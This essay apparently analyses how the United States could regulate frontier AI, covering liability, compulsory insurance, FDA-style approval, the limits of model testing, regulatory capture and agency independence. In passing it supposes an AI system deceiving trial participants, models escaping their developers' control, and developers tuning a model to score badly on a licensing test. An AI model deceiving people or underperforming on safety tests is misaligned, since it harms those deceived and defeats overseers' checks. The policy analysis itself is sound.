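Waiting is much better than a permanent rule because the government avoids paying for nine years of useless protection, an advantage economists call option value. But a rule the government can drop is better still, so the argument for waiting is mainly an argument against rules that are hard to repeal. An expiry date would help, though agencies and the companies that have adapted to them seldom ask Congress to let a rule lapse.

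The last row of the table is half of a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still change it easily but does not know what to change. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

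Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls frontier AI a classic case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to control later. The dilemma is a good reason to distrust detailed technical rules. A law written in 2023 might have focused on chatbots that give wrong answers and missed agents that share stolen passwords. The dilemma is a much weaker objection to hiring testers or requiring companies to report accidents, because these steps commit the government to very little.

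A year of waiting would also reveal less than it does in the example. The sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 project worked together for eight weeks and hardly changed their minds.

Learning also requires somebody to collect the evidence. Insurers began to sell cover against cyberattacks with little idea of how often attacks happened, because American companies did not have to report most of them. According to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), insurers then tried for more than two decades to gather the data themselves and failed. Congress did not pass a reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, and it had still not taken effect in October 2025. People who want to wait for better evidence about AI should therefore support a reporting rule now.

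Option value can also be a reason to hold back the technology. Jones cites an economic model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which it can be best to delay a transformative technology if the harm it does is irreversible. A developer can switch off an AI model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published. The case for a check before release is therefore stronger for models whose weights will be published than for those the developer will run itself.

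### Why rules and not lawsuits

A danger worth reducing may not need a regulator if the threat of lawsuits would reduce it just as much. Two of Shavell's four factors for choosing between liability and regulation appear to favour liability for AI, and the other two regulation, but their importance changes with the size of the harm.

**Knowledge.** Developers know more about their models than officials do. In Shavell's 1983 model, a regulator that cannot tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for safer companies and too lax for more dangerous ones. A single standard does less harm if the companies are alike, and the few frontier developers build fairly similar models. Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something the companies do not, which for AI might be classified information about pathogens or foreign hackers. A rule can then make a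 company guard against a danger it underestimates, whereas the threat of a lawsuit only makes it guard against dangers it knows about.

**Ability to pay.** In the earlier example of a trillion-dollar disaster, halving the 1 percent yearly chance saved society an expected $5 billion a year, but saved a company with $50 billion to lose only $0.25 billion. If that precaution cost $2 billion a year, it would make financial sense only for a company with at least $400 billion to lose.

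Some developers have that much. Trout put the market value of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the trillions in mid-2025. Shareholders in a $3 trillion company would bear the whole $1 trillion loss, so the company would have good reason to pay for the precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic were worth less than $400 billion then, but both have grown very quickly since. Trout thinks other pressures, such as the race for market share and founders' overconfidence, now distort safety decisions more than limited assets do.

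Even the largest companies could not pay for the worst harms. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). A $3 trillion company that caused a similar disaster would bear less than a fifth of the loss and would have no financial reason to prevent the rest.

A company has less reason to take a precaution if it may escape a lawsuit. If victims had only an even chance of tracing the harm to its source, the company with $50 billion would expect to save just $125 million from the precaution. This is a realistic worry with AI because, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out, the victim of malicious software may never learn that a criminal used AI to write it.

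Relying on the courts saves the cost of routine inspections, but that saving is small when there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers to inspect rather than a million small businesses. The courts also might not be working after a big enough catastrophe.

Liability therefore suits frontier AI best when the harm is moderate and easy to trace, and regulation suits it best when the harm is enormous. Shavell concluded in 1984 that society was broadly right to control typical accidents through the courts and serious hazards to health and the environment through direct rules. In Shavell's earlier model, liability also allows the regulator to set a lower standard, because companies that pose a greater danger will do more than the rules require. But if a company's assets are small enough compared with the harm, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to do more than the rules require.

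### Making companies pay for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to strengthen liability so that it works for catastrophes too. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues for strict liability, because under the negligence rule a company is not liable if it takes the same precautions as everyone else. Those precautions are not enough if nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model safe. A company that must pay for harm whatever precautions it took has a reason to look for better ones.

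Weil also proposes punitive damages for cases in which a disaster almost happens. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages would total $10 million. If the jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion. Weil would divide this amount among the victims, adding $20 million in punitive damages for each. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still exists, which it might not after a catastrophe.

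This would deal with the problem of limited assets, but only if dangerous systems usually fail in a small way first, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose the developer sees only a one in ten chance of such a revealing accident. It then expects to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The jury would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference, which could bankrupt many companies.

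Courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They normally do so only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are many times the actual loss. Weil's example multiplies the loss by 200. Juries would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and two sensible juries that heard different experts could reach estimates that differ a hundredfold.

Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate before the system has failed and with less evidence. This is a strong objection to a regulator that decides whether a model may be released. It is a weaker objection to a rule that requires a simple precaution, such as cutting off internet access during a hacking test, because the precaution is worthwhile at almost any plausible probability of harm.

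Even with Weil's reforms, courts could not address some other harms. Weil grants that no court will hold a company that publishes a model responsible for an accident that a rival causes while hurrying to catch up. He also accepts that some direct regulation of open models may be necessary.

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability may hurt the people it is meant to protect. Many people already have insurance against injury, and wider liability would in effect make them pay twice for the same protection. They would be worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded the extra cost.

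### Compulsory insurance

Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, because a developer might ignore a large but unlikely lawsuit but has to pay a premium every year. The insurer would test the company's models, or pay specialists to do so, and charge more for dangerous practices. Unlike an auditor, the insurer would lose its own money if it were too lenient. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay, so officials would not need to judge any models.

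Insurers have assessed the risks of new technologies before. American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Insurers have also covered satellites and nuclear reactors without a long record of accidents. Weil expects insurers to charge more when they are unsure of the risk, which would reward developers who let outsiders examine their models.

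The main limit is the amount of cover a company can buy, which Trout estimates at no more than about $20 billion on the commercial market. If the company with $50 billion to lose bought that much, the $2 billion precaution would save it and its insurers a combined $0.35 billion a year, so they would still have no financial reason to pay for it. Weil agrees that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks and wants public oversight of those risks to continue.

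Oxford Law Blogs proposes putting more money at stake by making all frontier developers jointly liable for whatever the company at fault cannot pay. If together they had more than $1 trillion to lose, the precaution would save them $5 billion, so they would want their competitor to take it. But they would need a way to inspect the competitor and make it comply, and a careful company might resent paying for a careless one.

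Catastrophe bonds could bring in investors from outside the industry. They would put up money in advance, collect regular payments from the developer, and lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurred. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI much safer, given the record of cyber insurers, who helped customers limit lawsuits more than prevent attacks. Cyber insurers mostly relied on questionnaires, because customers disliked close inspection and could go elsewhere. They often set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security earned little or no discount. Some of the lawyers they supplied after an attack did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, in case it came up in court.

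A legal requirement to buy insurance could avoid some of this. Trout proposes a mandate for catastrophic risks only, with a single specialised insurer that the leading developers might own together. Developers could not switch to a more lenient insurer, and each would have a reason to watch the others. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the proposal would not obviously benefit his employer, since it calls for one insurer rather than a competitive market.

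More than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and state officials had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal fund for losses too large for private insurers. The fund would help victims, but a developer that expected the government to pay for a catastrophe would have less reason to prevent one.

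Compulsory insurance would also resemble licensing. Under Weil's 2024 version, a developer could not release its model unless it found affordable cover or raised enough money to insure itself. An underwriter would then make much the same decision as a licensing official, but would not have to consider the benefits that the public loses when it refuses cover.

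## Whether a regulator could judge AI models well

An underwriter and a licensing official both have to tell a dangerous model from a safe one before it has hurt anybody. If officials cannot do this, a regulator that approves models removes little harm (*r* is close to zero) and still delays useful products. The FDA has been making this kind of judgement about drugs since 1938, and many proposals to license AI borrow from it.

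### How the FDA approves a drug

Approval regulation combines compulsory tests with a veto, as Carpenter and Ezell explain in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The tests tell the regulator what to veto, and the threat of a veto gives the company a reason to test properly. For a new drug, the FDA describes roughly these steps:

1. The company tests the drug on animals and tells the agency how it plans to test it on people.
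2. It runs trials in three phases, typically with 20 to 80 people, then up to about 300, then several hundred to about 3,000.
3. It applies for approval, and the agency has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review.
4. Doctors, chemists, statisticians and other specialists check the studies, and inspectors visit the factory.
5. The agency approves the drug or sends a letter explaining what is wrong. The company can then do more studies, ask for a hearing or withdraw.
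6. If the drug goes on sale, the agency watches for harm that the trials missed.

The company bears the burden of proof throughout, so the FDA can keep a drug off the market without showing that it is dangerous. Because every drug has side effects, "safe" means only that the benefits appear to outweigh the known risks.

The last step is necessary because trials are small. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has about a 74 percent chance of not appearing in a trial of 3,000 people. The agency is also weakest at this step. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those promises. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which draws on a workshop of experts on drugs and AI, concludes that a regulator has the most power before a product goes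 on sale, while the company still needs its permission.

### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can approve a harmful or useless product or block a good one. With a given test, it can make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common.

For decades, the FDA generally wanted two successful trials of a new drug. If a company tests 10,000 substances that do nothing, about 250 will pass one trial by luck, but only six will pass two, according to *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). If each trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works, then of 10,000 good drugs, 9,000 would pass one trial and 8,100 would pass two. The second trial would therefore keep out about 244 useless drugs and 900 good ones. It may also cost $30 million to $150 million.

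In that article Prasad and Makary, then leaders of the FDA, made one trial plus supporting evidence the default. They argued that biologists now understand much better how drugs work, so a second trial adds less. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials had concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the change. Despite the agency's experience, people who have run it still disagree about how much evidence is enough.

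The same trade-off applies to AI. Imagine 100 new models, of which 10 are dangerous. A test gives each a danger score, and the regulator blocks every model above a cut-off. The scores of each group follow a bell curve, and the dangerous models score two standard deviations higher on average. The regulator would then make these mistakes:

| | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
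| **Lenient cut-off** | 5 of 10 | 2 of 90 |
| **Middle cut-off** | 1.6 of 10 | 14 of 90 |
| **Strict cut-off** | 0.2 of 10 | 45 of 90 |
| **Middle cut-off, test twice as good** | 0.2 of 10 | 2 of 90 |

Moving from the middle cut-off to the strict one blocks about 31 more safe models and stops 1.4 more dangerous ones. That is worth doing if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 23 times as bad as blocking a safe one, which is clearly true for a model that could start a pandemic but probably not for one that sometimes gives bad legal advice. The last row matters most, because a better test reduces both kinds of mistake and changing the cut-off cannot.

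Officials also have a personal reason to be too strict. They are likely to be blamed if they approve a drug that deforms babies, but less likely to be blamed if they delay a good drug by two years, because the patients who die in the meantime usually never learn that it could have saved them.

### What the 1962 drug law cost

Economists have tried to measure this second mistake. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) estimated how the law affected innovation.

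Before 1962, growth in the market for prescription drugs led to more new drugs about two years later. Peltzman used this pattern to model how many new drugs there would have been without the 1962 law. His model predicted an average of 41 a year, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020). His counts, reprinted by Stanford University, show an average of 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and only 16 from 1963 to 1970.

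Peltzman found that although there were fewer new drugs, the share that were ineffective had not fallen, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile. He concluded that patients lost far more from the good drugs they never got than they saved by avoiding bad ones, and that the net effect was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

The drop is too large and sudden to dismiss, but the study compares one country before and after a single date. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even if Congress had done nothing. The easier discoveries may also have been running out. The model predicted new drugs from the size of the market, so it could not capture either change. The law was therefore probably not the only cause of the shortfall of 25 drugs a year.

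Critics of the FDA also point out that the new requirement to prove effectiveness would have done little about thalidomide, whose problem was safety. In Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, the economists Charles Hooper and David Henderson call the law the second and worse disaster. The FDA had already refused to approve thalidomide, using the power over safety it had held since 1938. The episode is therefore evidence for a safety check and against a costly demand for proof of effectiveness.

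Most proposals for frontier AI would test only for danger, so Peltzman's result applies to them less directly than their opponents suggest. It applies more to AI Now's proposal that developers show their systems work, which AI Now defends on the grounds that nobody can weigh benefits against risks without evidence of the benefits. That requirement is reasonable for software that reads X-rays. The developer of a general chatbot, however, would have to prove the value of millions of uses, most of which customers can judge for themselves.

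The 1962 law also ended a rule that let a company sell a new drug if the FDA raised no objection within a fixed time. After that, the company had to wait for approval. Peltzman's figures cannot separate the effects of the law's two changes. An AI law could use the older rule, so that a slow or understaffed office would not hold up every release.

Regulatory delays can shrink over time. The FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review a drug application between 1986 and 1992, and 10.1 months to review a standard one in 2018, according to Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Between those periods, companies began to pay fees in return for review deadlines, which let the agency hire more reviewers. Guha and colleagues add that the agency may also have saved some time by accepting weaker evidence. A ten-month review would still be very long for AI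 companies racing each other.

Fast approval matters most when a product is urgently needed. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic study, found that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The need for a model that finds software flaws might be similarly urgent if criminals are about to get a comparable one.

### The nuclear comparison

At the 2023 Senate hearing where Altman proposed licensing, he agreed that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, was a "great analogy" for the AI agency he wanted. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* replied that the NRC had regulated nuclear power "to near death", and that pollution from other power plants had killed people as a result. This is another example of the second mistake, and its victims are even harder to identify.

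The article gives no figures for how much of the decline was the NRC's fault, and the timing makes it hard to tell. The NRC opened in 1975. By then the oil crisis had slowed the growth in demand for electricity, borrowing had become more expensive, and utilities were cancelling reactors. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 brought stricter rules and frightened the public. Defenders of the NRC can therefore blame economics, and its critics can answer that rule changes during construction forced builders to redo finished work.

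Both can be right, because the causes multiply each other. If a utility has borrowed $4 billion for a half-built reactor, a year's delay costs it $200 million in interest at 5 percent and $600 million at 15 percent. Dividing responsibility for the extra $400 million between the regulator and the lenders makes little sense. Without a study that separates such effects, the NRC's history is weak evidence for either side.

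Each month spent waiting for a regulator's decision would cost AI developers more than it would cost an ordinary software company, because they have spent enormous sums on chips that lose value quickly. A regulator would do much less damage if it set its standard before a company began training a model and ruled on the model by a deadline.

### Where a model differs from a drug

Carpenter, a political scientist, is one of the leading historians of the FDA. He and Ezell ask which conditions make approval regulation workable for drugs, and find that frontier AI lacks many of them. They do not claim that approval regulation for AI is impossible.

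An AI model can change after a regulator approves it, while a drug remains the same molecule that was tested in the trial. A customer can train the model further on new data or connect it to tools that let it do things it could not do in the test. The regulator would have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. These changes also make evidence harder to combine. Doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but an accident with one version of a model may be weak evidence about the next version.

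An AI model can be dangerous before its release, unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, because someone can steal it. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so a check before sale would not have prevented it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes two checks for the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training and another before release. The first would come early enough, but the model would not exist yet, so the regulator could judge only the company's plans and security.

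Many drug companies run trials, but few enough that the FDA can keep track of them, and they often have a department for dealing with the agency. Frontier AI has far fewer leading developers, but the business that deploys a model often didn't build it and may know too little about it to test it.

Toxicologists know that drugs often damage the liver and can measure how often, but nobody has comparable figures for AI models escaping their developers' control. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, people can list what might go wrong but cannot put probabilities on it. Under deeper uncertainty, they cannot even complete the list. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions but did not imagine a large enough fall in house prices. Similarly, AI testers can only look for kinds of misuse that somebody has thought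 of.

The FDA knows which drug trials are under way because companies must register drugs before testing them on people. AI developers, by contrast, choose what to share, and some do not fully document their own tests. A company might also train a model without telling anyone. Data centres are hard to hide, so computing providers could report very large training runs, but this would work less well if powerful models became cheap to train.

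A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, but a copied AI model, or a virus designed with its help, could harm people in any country, including countries with strict rules. International agreement therefore matters much more for AI than for drugs.

Carpenter and Ezell think the most serious obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophe. Enforcement looks somewhat less difficult than they suggest, because there are so few developers to watch. Developers also release several models a year, so they would need a good relationship with the regulator for the next one. Carpenter and Ezell think a similar need is an important reason drug companies behave well. The lack of warning signs is as serious as they say.

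AI Now agrees that the FDA's method suits finished applications better than the general models they are built on, because nobody knows in advance everything people will do with a general model. This is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe for all purposes, but a weaker one against testing it for a few specific dangers. If a model can guide an amateur through making a virus, a regulator has reason to worry even without knowing the model's other uses. Such a test would be simpler than the FDA's because it would look for a dangerous ability and leave Congress to weigh the benefits.

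### What the tests of 2026 can measure

In July 2026, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that there is "no settled science" of assessing frontier models. They name several problems.

Benchmarks saturate, which means the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Test designers then have to write a harder one. A legal limit tied to a particular benchmark could be out of date before the regulator finished writing it.

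Testers often publish scores without a margin of error. If a regulator blocked any model that answered more than 88 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry, it would block a model that scored 90 and approve one that scored 85. But with 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly six or seven points either way, so the difference between the two models could easily be chance.

Rare failures are even harder to judge. If a model passes all 3,000 tests in a random sample, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts. At that rate, a model that handled 10 million similar requests a day could fail 10,000 times. A criminal will also keep trying requests until one works, rather than choosing them at random.

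Certificates also go out of date when developers update their models, a problem the FDA already has with medical AI. By August 2024 the agency had approved 950 AI devices, Guha and colleagues report, and it has begun to let makers describe in advance which changes they may make without a new review. This works for a device that does one job, but it would be harder for a frontier model, because a change meant to improve its coding skills might also make it better at hacking.

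Companies also still decide what testers may see, even in the White House's voluntary vetting of 2026. A law requiring access could fix this without any scientific progress.

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, point to other obstacles, including inconsistent documentation and a lack of standard tools and measures for auditors. A regulator could require every developer to keep the same records, but understanding how a model reaches its answers takes research, which a rule can't replace. Prasad and Makary felt able to drop the second drug trial because biologists can often explain why a drug works, and AI testers have much less of that kind of knowledge.

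The tests have some use despite these weaknesses. A regulator could act with some confidence when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, and keep monitoring the model when a test finds none. An approval system needs stronger evidence, because someone has to certify that the model is safe enough.

### Who would do the testing

Nguyen and colleagues consider skilled people the scarcest resource, and the government would struggle to outbid industry for them. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year, and AI companies can pay senior researchers several times that. CAISI's whole $15 million budget could employ 75 people at $200,000 each, or 15 at $1 million each, with nothing left for computers.

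Older regulators are much larger. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, 480 times CAISI's, though it also covers food, cosmetics and medical devices. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. A frontier regulator would need far fewer people, but they would have to be good enough to argue with the developers' own experts.

Guha and colleagues add that a new agency that managed to hire such people might take them from existing agencies, which are also short of them. They cite the Justice Department's programme on civil rights and AI, which listed a single lawyer and had asked for 24 full-time staff.

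Congress could exempt the regulator from the federal pay scale, as it has done for some financial agencies, or fund it through fees on developers. Higher pay would do less to keep the staff's knowledge current. Someone who left a laboratory two years ago may know little about how its current models work, so the regulator would have to keep hiring or borrow specialists for short periods. Staffing is therefore a serious but solvable problem, unlike the missing science, which higher pay can't supply.

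### Rules that need less judgement

Guha and colleagues, mostly lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, examined four common proposals and found practical problems with all of them:

| | What developers must do | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Publish facts about a model, or mark what it produces | Officials must be able to check the claims, and reliable marks for text may not exist |
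| **Registration** | Tell the government about certain models | Limits based on size or computing power can miss small but capable models |
| **Licensing** | Get permission before training or release | One standard has to cover unknown uses, and updates may need new licences |
| **Auditing** | Let outsiders check their claims | Auditors lack common standards and may depend on their clients |

Even the simpler rules fail if nobody enforces them. Sponsors of clinical trials have to post their results in a federal database. In a sample that Guha and colleagues cite, almost 55 percent of trials had broken the reporting rules. The fines could reach thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anybody. Companies also design products to avoid regulatory thresholds. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia made slower ones that fell just below the limit.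 An AI developer could similarly adjust a model to do badly on the test that decides whether it needs a licence.

Above all, they recommend that developers report accidents, as airlines and drug companies do, and that independent auditors check developers' claims, overseen by a public body like the one that inspects financial auditors. Neither measure requires officials to predict what a model will do. They oppose a single regulator for all AI because at least eight agencies already have powers over AI.

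The government can sometimes reduce a risk without judging the model. Guha and colleagues suggest inspecting laboratories that might make dangerous viruses to order, since a terrorist would need physical materials as well as instructions. Inspections would also reduce the danger from people who never use AI. Guha and colleagues also doubted that chatbots added much to what Wikipedia already offered. That doubt looked more convincing in 2024, before Zhang found that AI made novices about four times as accurate at biology tasks on a computer, though the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues left the question open. Inspecting laboratories would not reduce the risk of hacking, which needs no physical materials.

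A regulator can learn from accident reports only after accidents happen. Carpenter and Ezell see this problem in their own advice, which is to start with lighter rules such as registration and reporting, and use what regulators learn to improve the tests. Drug regulation grew this way. A 1906 law let the government act only against drugs already on sale, the FDA gained its check on safety in 1938, and the requirement to prove effectiveness came in 1962. But they warn that it might be hard to recover from a severe enough AI disaster, so a government cannot count on having decades to learn.

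AI Now gives a reason to hope that AI testing could develop faster. Before drug companies needed the FDA's approval, they had little reason to find out how their products worked, and the demand for evidence helped to create the science that the agency now relies on. Developers might likewise invest much more in measuring danger if they could not sell a model without good measurements. In that case, waiting for the science before requiring tests would be partly a mistake, because the requirement would help to create the science. Congress could require developers to run the tests and give officials the results now, but let the regulator block models only for dangers that its tests can reliably detect. Reliable tests for hacking may already be close, but nobody yet knows what a reliable test for loss of control would look like.

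## Whether a regulator could stay independent

A regulator with excellent tests could still ignore their results. It might approve a dangerous model because its staff have grown close to the developer, or because the president wants the model on sale. It might also block a safe one to please a competitor, or to punish a chief executive who has criticised the White House.

Rules that protect a regulator from industry influence often don't protect it from political pressure, and vice versa. A ban on taking jobs with AI companies does not stop a president from firing an official, and officials who are protected from firing may still favor companies they hope to work for.

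### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture usually happens without bribes. Suppose a rule would cost five AI developers $1 billion a year each and save the American public $10 billion. The country would gain, but each person would gain only about $29. A developer will pay lawyers and lobbyists for years to save $1 billion, and hardly anyone will write to Congress over $29. The economist Mancur Olson explained this advantage of small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

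The regulator also depends on the companies' data and engineers to understand the product, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Its staff may hope to work for the companies later, a pattern known as the revolving door. Developers pay far better than the government, so officials have a reason not to antagonize them.

Thierer and Chilson argue in their R Street Institute article that regulators of a single industry run the highest risk of losing their independence, partly because the agency and the industry both dislike disruption. This seems right, and it counts against a dedicated regulator. A frontier AI office would deal with the same few companies every day, while the FTC deals with thousands. But AI companies quarrel with each other, so the office would sometimes hear one developer's case against another.

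An industry may even want strict rules if they are harder on newcomers than on existing firms. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

### Sacks's charge against Amodei

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan of November 2026 "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He wrote that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

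Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half.

Anthropic had answered the general charge before Sacks made his version of it. In a statement reproduced by The Code, it said it tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that California's SB 53 exempts companies below a certain size. With such an exemption, the start-up in the example would pay nothing. Amodei also presented his November plan as an outline for *frontier* legislation, so it would not cover most of the custom models Sacks had in mind unless the law counted an adapted frontier model as a new one.

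But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, because people can download and alter them until few safeguards remain. Congress will struggle to exempt small developers while still covering dangerous small models. An exemption also does little for a company just large enough to lose it, which may be the company most likely to challenge the leaders.

Anthropic has something to gain from a slowdown, because the leader stays ahead if every company slows down equally. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market when Amodei called for one. This is a reason to read the plan carefully, but it doesn't show that the plan is bad. Bans on Sunday alcohol sales, for example, had the same effect whoever asked for them. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that bootleggers supported these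 bans for profit and Baptists supported them on principle.

The details of company proposals are better evidence than motives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework published by OpenAI and found that it specified the preemption of state law far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Preemption would relieve the company, whereas the parts that were mostly missing would constrain it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) responds sensibly to this kind of worry by supporting regulation but not leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

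### How often capture happens

People often call an agency captured because they dislike its decisions. The FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that a critic should have to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry worked to bring this about. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. Of the two, only strong capture is a reason to abolish an agency rather than repair it.

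Studies of the revolving door between regulators and industry have had mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them. But Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) that financial companies tended to take less risk after hiring a former regulator. A company may hire an official as a reward for leniency, or because it needs someone who understands the rules. Banning an AI regulator's staff from ever joining a developer would prevent such rewards, but would make it much harder for the regulator to hire good people.

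*Insulating Agencies* (2010), by the legal scholar Rachel Barkow, examines how to protect an agency when one side has far more money and organisation than the other. Barkow argues that lawyers pay too much attention to whether the president can fire an agency's leaders, and that other features also matter: its source of funding, limits on its officials' other employment, its ability to publish information that the public will notice, its relations with other agencies, and whether state officials can enforce the same law.

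Members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission had protection from removal, but Congress controlled the agency's budget, and its staff shrank from nearly 1,000 in 1980 to about 400 in 2007. A company that cannot influence an agency's inspectors can still lobby Congress to reduce their number.

### When the industry funds a public regulator

Fees on developers would give an AI regulator money without a yearly fight over taxes. They might also make it treat developers as customers.

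The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that oversaw savings banks, is the standard warning about regulators losing their independence. Washington Mutual provided between 12 and 15 percent of the agency's revenue from 2003 to 2008. A Senate subcommittee found that the agency had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over about five years but had rarely forced it to correct them. The bank collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the agency two years later.

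The fees banks paid their regulators were especially dangerous because a bank could change its charter and pay a different regulator instead. If Congress set the fees by law and gave AI developers only one federal regulator, developers could not take their fees elsewhere to avoid strict inspections.

Company fees cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs, and the law that authorises them expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates its performance goals, including its review deadlines, with the industry. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If Carpenter is right, the deadlines attached to the fees caused harm, and Congress could avoid this by making the fees permanent and keeping companies out of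 the talks over deadlines.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

Until June 2026, Congress also had a standard way to limit a president's influence, which was to create a commission whose members the president could remove only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had upheld this "for-cause" protection for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. He wrote only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglecting their duties. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the firing by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision.

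Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who use it on his behalf. He found that the FTC uses executive power when it writes rules with the force of law, investigates companies and decides cases against them, and sues them in court. A commission that wrote safety rules for AI, fined developers or blocked their models would use much the same powers.

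The Court did not extend this reasoning to the Federal Reserve. Roberts left open the possibility that Congress may protect Fed governors from removal, because the Fed follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which presidents did not fully control. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join this passage. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld a narrow limit on removing Fed governors because of the history of independent monetary policy, according to Jones Day (2026). An AI commission would have no such history, and Sunstein, who wants his commission to be independent, thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress can make it so.

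Congress could include for-cause protection in an AI law anyway, but the president might then end up with control of a powerful agency that Congress had meant to keep independent of him. When the Court has found such protections unconstitutional, it has usually struck them out and kept the rest of the law.

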